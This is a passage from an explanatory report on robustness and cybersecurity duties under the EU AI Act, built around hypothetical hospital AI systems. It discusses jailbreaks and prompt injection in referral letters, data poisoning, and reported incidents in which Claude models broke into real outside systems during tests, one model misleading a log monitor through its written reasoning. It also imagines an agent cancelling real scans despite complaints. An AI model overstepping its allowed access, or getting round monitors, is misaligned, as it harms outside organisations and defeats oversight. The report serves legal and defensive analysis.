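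Newer and more capable models have not removed the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave agents built on 15 models five attempts at each task, using temperature zero where the model allowed it. They score consistency separately from accuracy:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task the agent solves five times out of five scores 1, and one it solves four times out of five scores 0.36. A task it fails every time also scores 1, because the failure is predictable. Consistency was low for all 15 models, though accuracy had risen considerably over two years of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their choice of method varies more. They contrast this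 inconsistency with aviation, where regulators require flight-critical software to behave deterministically.

If a hospital let an agent rearrange appointments, one successful trial would be poor evidence that the agent would handle the same request correctly the next day.

### What a matching hash establishes

Security teams already have tools that help repeat a run. Version control stores every past state of the code, so the hospital can retrieve the resizing program it used in March. A hash can confirm that the parameter file is the one from March, and a digital signature on the log can show whether anyone has altered the recorded score.

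Some software projects also use reproducible builds. Several people independently build the program from the same source code, using a process strict enough that each should get exactly the same file. If the files' hashes match, they have good evidence that the program users install was built from the published code with nothing added.

The equivalent for the classifier would be to train it again from the vendor's data and code and compare the hashes of the two parameter files. A match would be strong evidence that nobody had altered the parameters after training. But the check requires a whole training run, and a rounding difference in one parameter changes the hash, so a mismatch could result from tampering or just from a different graphics processor. A match also wouldn't reveal poisoned labels, since both training runs would use them.

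A matching hash also doesn't show that the model behaves as it did before. The 1,000 requests about Feynman went to one model with fixed parameters, so a hash check would have passed every time, even though the model gave 80 different answers. And the hash doesn't cover the type of processor, which affects rounding.

When a supplier hosts the model, the hospital has no file to hash and may have only a version name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of a coding agent and a hosted model 52 times each, with the task, agent version and model name fixed. The agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. In the median pairing, the AUC of the delivered programs had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. Some of this variation may have come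 from the suppliers, who can change the build or routing behind a model name without telling anyone. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the delivered prediction models from the agents' code, the AUC stayed within about 0.0002. It therefore makes sense to keep the program an agent delivers, because it can be easy to rebuild even when the agent's work is hard to repeat.

A repeatable result can still be wrong, so correctness needs a separate check. An agent that made up the same plausible number five times would pass a stability check. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent set-ups on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the set-up, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs. They separately checked whether the benchmark's own grader confirmed a pass, whether the agent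 had computed its answer, and whether it had reported its work truthfully. Of 84 recorded passes, only 19 met all these conditions and were also stable.

### Randomness as a defence

Some protections against attack make a system less repeatable. Randomised smoothing, for example, can classify an X-ray by adding random noise to many copies of it and taking a vote on the results. With 1,000 copies, a result that wins 90% of the votes on average will practically never change on a second run. But if it wins 52% on average, about one run in ten will give the opposite answer. The affected patients are borderline cases, whose results people are most likely to dispute.

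The hospital can make such a vote repeatable by recording the seed for the noise. It must keep the seed secret until the vote is over, because the mathematical guarantee assumes that the attacker chose the alteration without knowing the noise. An attacker who could predict the noise might find an alteration that changes the result of that vote. Using a fresh, unpredictable seed for each X-ray and storing it in a restricted log gives the hospital most of the benefits of both repeatability and the guarantee.

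A predictable system is also easier to probe from outside. Suppose an attacker brightens one point of an X-ray and the score changes by 0.0003. If the classifier always gives the same image the same score, the attacker learns the effect of that point from two queries. If the system adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, the attacker has to average many answers to see the effect. Reducing the noise to the size of the effect takes about

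(0.01 ÷ 0.0003)² ≈ 1,100 queries

for each version of the image. With a limit of 500 scores a day, that is more than two days' work per version, and an X-ray has thousands of points. The protection is only a delay, though, and it disappears if the attacker steals the parameter file. Noise also makes the hospital's own tests less precise, so limiting queries and showing fewer decimal places are probably better places to start.

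Trying to remove randomness can make results worse, too. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, where its scores still varied. Another model did about equally well at both settings. A hospital that sets its assistant's temperature to zero to make auditing easier should check how the change affects accuracy.

### Replaying one disputed reading

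When the March X-ray scores 0.61 in October, the investigators need to know how much the score normally varies. If the hospital has rerun a few hundred stored X-rays and no score moved by more than 0.001, a difference of 0.13 needs an explanation. If scores routinely move by 0.2, the investigators can't tell whether an intruder changed something. The more repeatable a system is in normal use, the smaller the interference they can detect.

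They can then restore the March conditions and change one thing at a time. If the March version of the model gives 0.48 again, the later update explains the difference, and the original result was probably an ordinary error by an older model. If the score is 0.61 instead, the image, the model or the settings differ from those the hospital used, or the record is incomplete. Comparing hashes would narrow this down. Even an exact replay can't rule out an attack that happened before March, because a poisoned or doctored input gives the same wrong score every time.

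To do this for any patient, the hospital needs the following:

| What to keep | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The X-ray as it arrived, with its hash and scanner details | A compressed or resized copy may get a different score |
| The parameter file, its version and its hash | A version number is useless if nobody kept the file |
| The threshold and other settings on that day | The same score can lead to a different flag |
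| The resizing program and software libraries | An update can change the numbers that reach the model |
| The processor type, number format and batch size | These affect rounding |
| Any random seed | Without it, nobody can repeat a randomised calculation exactly |
| The full score, the flag and the time | The investigators need something to compare the replay with |
| What the radiologist saw and decided | The classifier may have been right and its flag overlooked |

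Most of this is the same for thousands of X-rays, so the hospital can store each set-up once and record which one produced each score. The vendor has to supply some of the details, and the hospital should ask for them in the contract. The log can keep the full score even if the viewer shows only a flag, but the full score would help an attacker, so the hospital should restrict access to the log.

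The High-Level Expert Group on AI covers part of this list under transparency, not under technical robustness. Its 2020 checklist includes questions about whether developers can trace which data and which model led to a decision, and whether they log the decisions adequately. A team that worked through only the reproducibility questions could miss these.

For the referral assistant, the hospital should also keep the letter, the system prompt, every document the assistant consulted and its complete answer. If a supplier runs the model, an exact replay may be impossible, and the stored answer is the only reliable record of what the assistant wrote. The hospital can still send the same letter many times and count how often the error returns. If it never returns, that is only weak evidence that the complaint is mistaken, because an error that occurs in 0.8% of runs, as "New York City" did in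 the Feynman test, has only a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 100 replays.

Before a dispute arises, the hospital can find gaps in its records by replaying ten randomly chosen readings from last month. If one doesn't match the original, the staff who changed a setting may still remember doing it.

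## Which failures fit neither requirement cleanly?

Article 15 of the AI Act is usually read as covering accidents in paragraph 4, on robustness, and deliberate attacks in paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. Replaying a disputed result can show what went wrong but not whether anyone intended it, so it may not settle which paragraph applies. The division also works poorly when an authorized user attacks the system, when the harmful instruction comes from a document, when nobody knows the cause, or when an AI agent breaks into something with no attacker involved. The hospital examples below assume that the systems are high-risk.

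### A permitted user who talks the assistant round

Suppose the hospital's referral assistant is allowed to mark a scan as urgent only if the referring doctor asks. A booking clerk with a valid login tells the assistant that the doctor has phoned and that the form is broken. After she tries a few times, it marks her cousin's routine scan as urgent. She has not guessed a password or opened a file she wasn't allowed to see.

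Researchers call this a jailbreak. Whether paragraph 5 covers it depends on the words "unauthorised third parties". If "unauthorised" describes a person, the paragraph doesn't cover the clerk, because the hospital gave her access. If it describes what the person does, she was unauthorised once she bypassed the assistant's restrictions. "Third party" fits her poorly on either reading, since she works for the organisation that uses the system.

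Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, as a form of misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* interprets Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to bypass a system's safeguards, although paragraph 5 doesn't mention users. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC could support either view. Its definition of an attack includes trying to "make unauthorized use of an asset", which fits the clerk fairly well, but it defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties".

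The Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models are clearer. Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that cybersecurity has to address. Article 15 probably omits jailbreaks because lawmakers hadn't thought of them, though the contrast with Recital 115 could suggest a deliberate choice. Article 15's wording about third parties dates from the 2021 proposal, before chatbots were in wide use.

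Paragraph 4 may apply instead, because it covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, and accepting the clerk's story was an error. Either way, Article 9 requires the vendor to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the vendor can easily foresee that staff will try to move a relative up the queue.

Intent can also be hard to establish from a conversation. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The conversations could have looked much the same whether a customer was asking for a discount in good faith or testing the agent's limits.

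The best control works even if someone can easily persuade the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model, with separate authorisation for each action. At the hospital, the booking software could block a scan from being marked as urgent unless the doctor's request was attached.

### Hidden instructions and an innocent user

When someone hides an instruction in a referral letter, the third party is easier to identify, because the clerk who opens the letter has done nothing wrong and the person who wrote the instruction had no authority over the assistant. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats retrieved content that manipulates an agent into breaking a policy as precisely the kind of attack Article 15 is meant to address. Prompt injection isn't among the attacks listed in paragraph 5, but Nolte and colleagues regard that list as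 non-exhaustive.

The same failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose a clinic writes letters with its own AI tool, and the letter template includes an instruction to that tool: "Leave medication out of the summary." The line stays in the letter by mistake. The hospital's assistant follows it, and the radiologist never learns that the patient takes a blood thinner. Nobody tried to alter the assistant's behaviour, so this belongs under paragraph 4, which mentions interaction with "other systems". But the weakness is the same as in the attack, because the model treated part of a document as an instruction.

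The hospital's logs may not help separate the two cases, because they will show the assistant using its own valid account at the request of an authorised member of staff. An investigator would have to find the letter and then ask the clinic how the line got into it.

A control that limits the damage would help in both cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority that adopts a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people. The hospital's assistant would do all three if it read outside letters, looked up patient records and changed bookings by itself. The hospital could have a person approve each change, or remove the assistant's access to records. Neither measure would stop the assistant from writing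 an incomplete summary, so the radiologist also needs to see the original letter.

### Wrong labels with no known cause

Suppose the vendor discovers that 50 of its training X-rays show disease but have the label "clear". If nothing else differs, these labels will produce the same classifier whether someone entered them by mistake or changed them on purpose.

The legal classification of faulty data depends on the cause. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which derives a list of risks from Articles 9 to 15, assigns erroneous data to Article 10(3), on the quality of datasets, and model poisoning to Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC's definition of data poisoning requires an attacker. An honest mistake would therefore fall under Article 10 and the accuracy requirement in Article 15(1), and perhaps under Article 15(4) as an error within the system. Sabotage would also fall under Article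 15(5). Nobody can tell which provisions apply until the cause is known.

The draft standard defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than protection from improper changes. It also counts any event that compromises the integrity of the system or its assets as a cybersecurity incident. Taken literally, these definitions could make an honest labelling mistake a cybersecurity incident. The draft probably wasn't meant to go that far, since it defines cybersecurity itself in terms of malicious third parties.

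Even proven sabotage might fall outside the opening words of paragraph 5, because an employee whose job is to edit labels is authorised to do so and is not obviously a third party. But the later passage on data poisoning refers to attacks on the training data with no mention of who carries them out, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on this gap.

The vendor can estimate how likely sabotage is by updating its initial odds as evidence comes in:

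new odds of sabotage = old odds × (chance of the evidence if sabotage ÷ chance of the evidence if honest error)

Suppose it initially thinks honest error is 20 times as likely as sabotage, so the odds of sabotage are 1 to 20. It then finds that 40 of the 50 wrong labels came from one annotator, who labelled only a tenth of the images. This points to the annotator but is weak evidence of motive, because a careless or badly trained person could produce the same cluster. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. All 40 errors marked diseased images as clear, but this is also weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. Random slips would go in both directions, but someone who had misunderstood an instruction about faint shadows could easily make the same error 40 times.

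The history of the labels is more useful. If the annotator first labelled the 40 images correctly and then changed them all the night before training, the vendor might judge this 100 times as likely with sabotage as without it. That would raise the odds of sabotage from 1:20 to 5:1, a probability of about 83%. The vendor can learn this only from a log of every edit, since the finished dataset contains just the final labels.

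To prevent wrong labels, two radiologists could label each X-ray separately and send disagreements to a third. This catches most individual slips and a lone saboteur, unless the saboteur can edit the final labels. It does not catch a mistake in the instructions that both radiologists followed.

### Break-ins without an attacker

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were off limits. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

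The incidents involved four models and seven test runs. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped once it concluded that the systems were real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A separate case at the UK AI Security Institute is not counted among the four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers in that case had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

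Anthropic changed how it classified the incidents. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the three then known "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its September assessment classified the behaviour as misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. The assessment identified biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

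The main evidence for the change came from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acted much the same and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous, so a false belief that the systems were simulated does not fully explain its actions. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the July explanation was not entirely wrong.

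Article 15 did not directly govern these tests. Claude is a general-purpose model and not in itself a high-risk system, and Nolte and colleagues note that the requirements apply during development and testing only if a provider tests a system in real-world conditions. A similar failure could happen in a hospital, though. Suppose a hospital tells a new booking agent to practise on a copy of the calendar, but someone has connected the agent to the live calendar. The agent cancels 40 real scans and continues even after patients write to complain.

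Paragraph 5 does not fit, because no third party tried to alter the agent's behaviour. The wrong connection fits paragraph 4 well, as a fault in the system's environment. Ignoring the complaints is less clearly an "error" or "fault". *Regulating AI Agents* reads paragraph 4 as mainly about technical faults, and as largely excluding the pursuit of goals in unintended ways. That reading seems too narrow, since an agent that ignores clear signs that its patients are real has made an error in the ordinary sense. But the paper is right that redundancy, the remedy paragraph 4 suggests, would do little, because a back-up agent with the same false information might cancel the same scans.

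These events were operational failures for the tester, but they were also ordinary security breaches for the organisations that Claude entered. According to Anthropic's July report, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and access points that required no login. Stronger passwords would have helped the organisations whether the intruder was a criminal or a misdirected agent.

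The law may leave a gap for agents that are not high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says the Cyber Resilience Act can require these agents to be secure but cannot require them to avoid harming people in normal operation. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to addressing this problem for the largest models. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it lists loss of control among four risks that providers have to assess.

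Isolation was the control that mattered most, and someone should have tested it from inside the environment before the first run. Anthropic also thinks a prompt that clearly listed the permitted systems would probably have helped. As a further layer, it tested several monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment | Caught the behaviour reliably |
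| Filters that stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Filter for dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Monitor that reviews records afterwards | Would have caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

The last monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it was misled by the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. A monitor that depends on an agent's account of its situation can make the same mistake as the agent.

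### One requirement or two?

These cases provide the best arguments for combining robustness and cybersecurity requirements. Wrong labels have the same effect whatever their cause, and the hospital would use the same checks to find it. Filters built to stop human attackers would also have stopped a model that no attacker was directing. A rule that sorts failures by intent is also hard to apply when investigators learn the intent last, if at all.

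The cause is even harder to find when an agent changes over time. An agent's behavior may shift gradually because it keeps a memory of past work, or because an attacker has altered that memory. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider cannot distinguish normal variation from real change unless it regularly saves the agent's memory, tools and permissions. It concludes that high-risk agents whose changes cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, including Article 15. This applies whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

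Accidents and attacks can also lead to one another. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want to keep the two fields separate, but they describe how an attacker can exploit an existing flaw and how repairing it can create a new vulnerability. If one team fixes the flaw and another tests for attacks, someone has to tell the second team about the repair.

Testing provides the strongest argument for keeping two requirements. Suppose one in every 10,000 small changes to an X-ray reverses the diagnosis. If every X-ray undergoes one such change by chance, the hospital's 300 a day will produce a reversal about once every 33 days. A vendor that tries 1,000 random changes has only about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one:

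1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

An attacker with a copy of the model can keep trying inputs until one works, then use it on a chosen patient. Resistance to attack therefore has to be judged by the worst case rather than by the average failure rate, which is what matters for accidents. A combined requirement with a single pass mark could let a vendor offset poor resistance to attack with good results on ordinary scanners.

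Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but detecting an attacker's changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. The analogy partly supports the other side, because the keyed code also detects accidental damage. But neither code repairs the message; that requires error correction, which is designed for accidental damage.

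The two kinds of weakness should also be disclosed differently. The instructions should list the scanners that make the classifier unreliable, but the vendor should be more careful about publishing the exact alterations that fool it. Lin and colleagues note that openness can help people find faults but can also help attackers.

Different teams and duties are a weaker reason for separating the two requirements. A security specialist can't judge whether a lung is healthy, but a hospital can give two teams different jobs under one requirement. The Act words the two duties differently, requiring organisational measures only for robustness, but that difference is a consequence of the split and doesn't justify it.

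On balance, separate robustness and cybersecurity requirements work better before a system is released, when the vendor has to choose tests and report the results separately. Once the system is in use, the hospital has to contain a failure before it knows the cause, so a combined approach works better. Nothing in Article 15 stops a hospital from handling both kinds of failure through one incident procedure.

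A hospital's incident form should let staff record the cause as "unknown". If they had to choose between "fault" and "attack", most would probably choose "fault", and the IT department might reinstall the AI system before anyone had saved the logs.

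## Can meeting cybersecurity rules count as meeting the robustness rules?

Meeting cybersecurity rules does not count as meeting the robustness rules. Under EU law, providers of high-risk AI systems have several shortcuts for proving cybersecurity, but none of them covers robustness or accuracy. A provider can still use the results of security work, such as a record of how quickly a system recovered from a failure, as evidence of robustness. Without a shortcut, however, it has to persuade a regulator that the evidence is good enough.

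### Presumption of conformity

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Without further guidance, the X-ray vendor has to decide what is appropriate for a lung classifier and defend that decision. A presumption of conformity makes this easier. If the vendor follows approved technical rules, regulators have to assume it meets the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

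The approved rules are usually a harmonised standard. The Commission requests one from European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Their experts write a draft and put it to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor that follows the standard before it is cited gets no presumption of conformity.

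Under Article 40(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, even cited standards give the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard covers doctored images but not poisoned training data, the vendor still has to prove separately that it dealt with poisoning. For the same reason, a cybersecurity standard gives no presumption of robustness.

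### Which laws apply to the classifier

The X-ray classifier comes under both the AI Act and the EU's medical device regulation. The trade association MedTech Europe noted in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that the negotiators of the 2026 amendment had not agreed a separate approach for medical technologies. They did agree one for machinery, whose own law will take over the AI requirements. The device rules could still become the main framework under a Commission proposal from December 2025, which the law firm Taylor Wessing describes in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

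The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a security law for digital products, does not apply to the classifier because Article 2(2) excludes products that fall under the medical device regulation. The vendor therefore can't use the shortcut in Article 12, even if its product would pass every test.

The hospital's referral assistant might qualify. If a software company sells it to hospitals and it counts as high-risk but not as a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act would cover it as a "product with digital elements". If the company offers it only as an online service, the Act might not apply, because it covers remote processing only where a product needs that processing to work. Recital 12 assigns software sold as a service to NIS 2, the directive on network security.

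| Shortcut for cybersecurity | X-ray classifier | Referral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard under the AI Act | Available once the Official Journal cites one | Available once the Official Journal cites one |
| Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act | Not available | Available if the company sells it as a product |
| Certificate under Article 42(2) of the AI Act | Available if a suitable scheme covers it | Available if a suitable scheme covers it |

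### Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 12 sets three conditions. The product must meet the law's essential cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer's processes must meet separate requirements for handling vulnerabilities, which normally apply for at least five years. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance, must demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

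If the assistant meets all three, the law treats it as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. But Article 12 begins "Without prejudice to the requirements relating to accuracy and robustness", so Taylor Wessing (2025) advises that Article 15 still governs accuracy and robustness. The company still has to show that the assistant summarises letters correctly and keeps working when a clinic changes its letter template.

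The declaration must demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires, a condition that is easy to overlook. The essential requirements apply to all kinds of digital products, so a company might try to meet them with secure logins and prompt updates while its assistant still obeyed instructions hidden in referral letters. Its declaration would then not satisfy the condition. *Recital 77* of the AI Act adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the AI system, including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Article 12 therefore reduces duplicated paperwork, but the company probably still has to do most of the testing.

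Providers also normally avoid a second assessment, because Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act lets the AI Act's assessment procedure cover both sets of cybersecurity rules. The exception applies to some products that the European Union classes as important or critical, for instance because other systems depend on them for security. If the AI Act would let the provider of such a product assess itself, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures apply to the cybersecurity part. The AI Act's procedure still covers accuracy and robustness in either case.

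The 2026 amendment copied this shortcut into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The new paragraph mentions only the cybersecurity requirements and takes its conditions from Article 12(1), which suggests that its effect is no wider, even though it does not repeat the words about accuracy and robustness. In Recital 19, the European Parliament and Council also state that they wanted to make the existing rule more visible, not to change how the two laws interact.

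Older commentary can mislead on these points. MediaLaws, written before either law was final, calls the provision Article 8, its number in the Commission's proposal (*Article 8*, 2022), and leaves out the condition on the declaration. It also places the certificates in Article 42 of the AI Act under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the final text refers to the Cybersecurity Act of 2019.

### Certificates under Article 42(2)

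The Cybersecurity Act lets the EU set up certification schemes for digital products and services. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42*, a high-risk AI system with a certificate or statement of conformity from such a scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, provided the scheme's references have been published in the Official Journal. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, would not qualify because it isn't issued under one of these schemes.

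This route is open to medical devices, so the X-ray vendor could use it. But the last clause of *Article 42*, paragraph 2, limits the presumption to the requirements that the certificate covers. If the certifier examined only the viewer's login and the encryption of stored images, the vendor still has to prove that the model resists doctored X-rays.

The Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidents, so a certificate might also record that the system recovered from a power cut. The vendor can include that result in its robustness file as relevant evidence, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the robustness requirements, because Article 42(2) covers only cybersecurity.

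The AI Act uses "presumed" for the shortcuts based on standards and certificates, but "deemed" for products that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act. Lawyers usually allow evidence against a presumption but treat a deeming rule as final. The difference may matter little here, because the deeming rule applies only if the declaration demonstrates the required protection, and a regulator could still argue that it doesn't.

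### The standards in December 2026

None of the planned standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is finished. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the furthest along. The German standards body DIN published it on 15 May 2026 and still lists it as a draft, although the public enquiry closed in July (DIN, 2026). Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites a final version.

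ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, reports that the draft standard for quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January. However, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the same standard as published by July. A failed vote on prEN 18282 might therefore delay the standard by months rather than years.

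The standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. In February 2026 a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both, and the drafting group was about to send it to the Commission before a public enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité listed three parts of prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy or robustness. Separate projects for the two began on 4 August. DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-4) and robustness as Part 5 (prEN 18229-5). Both are still at the project stage.

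The committee probably made the split just to have one subject per document, since it also divided the old Part 1 into separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. The split does not seem to reflect a particular view of robustness. The numbering has changed as well, so "prEN 18229-2" in guidance from early 2026 refers to the old joint draft, although that number now belongs to the part on transparency.

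With separate documents, the Commission could cite a finished standard on accuracy without waiting for the one on robustness, because a presumption of conformity covers one requirement at a time.

The disadvantage is that the three subjects share evidence. The vendor needs an ordinary accuracy figure to calculate how much accuracy the system loses on a new scanner or under attack. If Part 4 required sensitivity and Part 5 required overall accuracy, the vendor would have to calculate both on the same X-rays, and the figures in its two files would not match. The attack test comes under a third document, from a different working group. If the vendor keeps the score and the correct diagnosis for every test image, it can calculate whatever measures the final standards require without repeating the tests.

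For some regulated products, a missing robustness standard could also make a complete cybersecurity standard less useful. Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. Under the AI Act's amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a high-risk system may do this only if it has applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements for such systems, so a cybersecurity standard alone would not be enough.

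The Cyber Resilience Act has its own standards. The first came out on 18 November 2026 and sets general principles for many kinds of product, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 others are in preparation.

### Are general standards too vague?

A general standard can leave a provider unsure what to test. Tamponi and colleagues point out that by late 2025 the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report with an overview of methods for neural networks. The X-ray vendor would not learn from it how many scanners to test or how large a fall in sensitivity to accept.

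The new drafts may not solve this. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector". Another difficulty is that copyright keeps standards from being freely available. The English draft of prEN 18282 costs at least €149.80, which is little to a vendor but may deter a patient group that wants to comment.

One reply is that the AI Act covers systems as different as CV filters and lung classifiers, so some document has to set out common terms and methods before anyone can write the details. The Serbian standards body's entry for the old joint draft, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), also mentions adapting the requirements to "specific stakeholders, domains or applications". Another committee draft, prEN 18281, covers measuring the accuracy of computer vision systems such as the lung classifier. The European Parliament and Council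 now require the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together. For medical devices, such a standard could include the detail a general one lacks.

Tamponi and colleagues want to supplement general standards with field-specific ones and with a public repository of tests and benchmarks that providers could add to. The repository would keep up with new methods much better than a printed standard. But a presumption of conformity depends on a fixed text that the Commission has reviewed. Unless the Commission reviewed every change to the repository, a provider that used a recent addition would get useful advice but no presumption of conformity.

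According to MediaLaws, only precise technical standards can resolve the overlap between the EU's cybersecurity laws. That is plausible for login pages and encryption, where engineers largely agree on good practice. Precise standards are harder to set for robustness, because how much loss of sensitivity is acceptable depends on the disease and on what the radiologists do with the flags.

### The faster procedure

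In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, the standards bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

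*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of the technical committee objected. They argued that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps weaken consensus, the basic principle of standard-setting, and could have serious unintended consequences. Leaving comments for the next version also creates a practical problem. If a hospital physicist showed during the enquiry that a robustness test missed a common scanner fault, a vendor could still gain a presumption of conformity by following the uncorrected text.

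CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the full working groups would see each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The vote on quality management partly supports this defence, since national members rejected a draft they considered inadequate, but it is not evidence against the objection about comments on drafts that pass.

The measures to speed up drafting have not saved enough time for robustness. CMS lists trustworthiness among the subjects of the accelerated drafts, so the joint draft on accuracy and robustness was very probably one of them. The two drafts that replaced it started as new projects only in August 2026 and will almost certainly miss the end-of-year target.

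The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees AI standards. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman acknowledged that a reply of 12 February 2026 had clarified several key aspects of the Commission's role.

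### When the duties start

The final amendment sets fixed start dates for the high-risk duties, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, so the duties will begin even if the robustness standard is still a draft. The Commission had originally proposed linking the start to whether standards and other support were ready. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own timetable, and Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* gives the starting date for Article 12.

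| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws can replace AI Act requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
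| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If the referral assistant counts as a stand-alone system, its AI Act duties could start nine days before the shortcut in Article 12 applies. Few companies will launch a product in those nine days, but any that do will probably have to show that it meets the cybersecurity requirements another way.

The transitional rule for older products matters more. The European Parliament and Council exempt systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. If the vendor sells its first classifier in July 2028, a private hospital could buy an identical one in 2029 that nobody has assessed for robustness under the AI Act. Medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities,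 which may include those sold to public hospitals, would have to comply by August 2030. The amendment leaves open whether retraining the classifier on new X-rays would count as a significant change.

### Sorting the vendor's evidence

Suppose the vendor expects to need a full assessment and already has five kinds of evidence. Its security department ran the first two tests in the table, and its engineers and medical staff ran the others.

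| Evidence | Requirement it mainly supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test, in which testers try to break into the system | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Resistance to doctored X-rays from a permitted sender |
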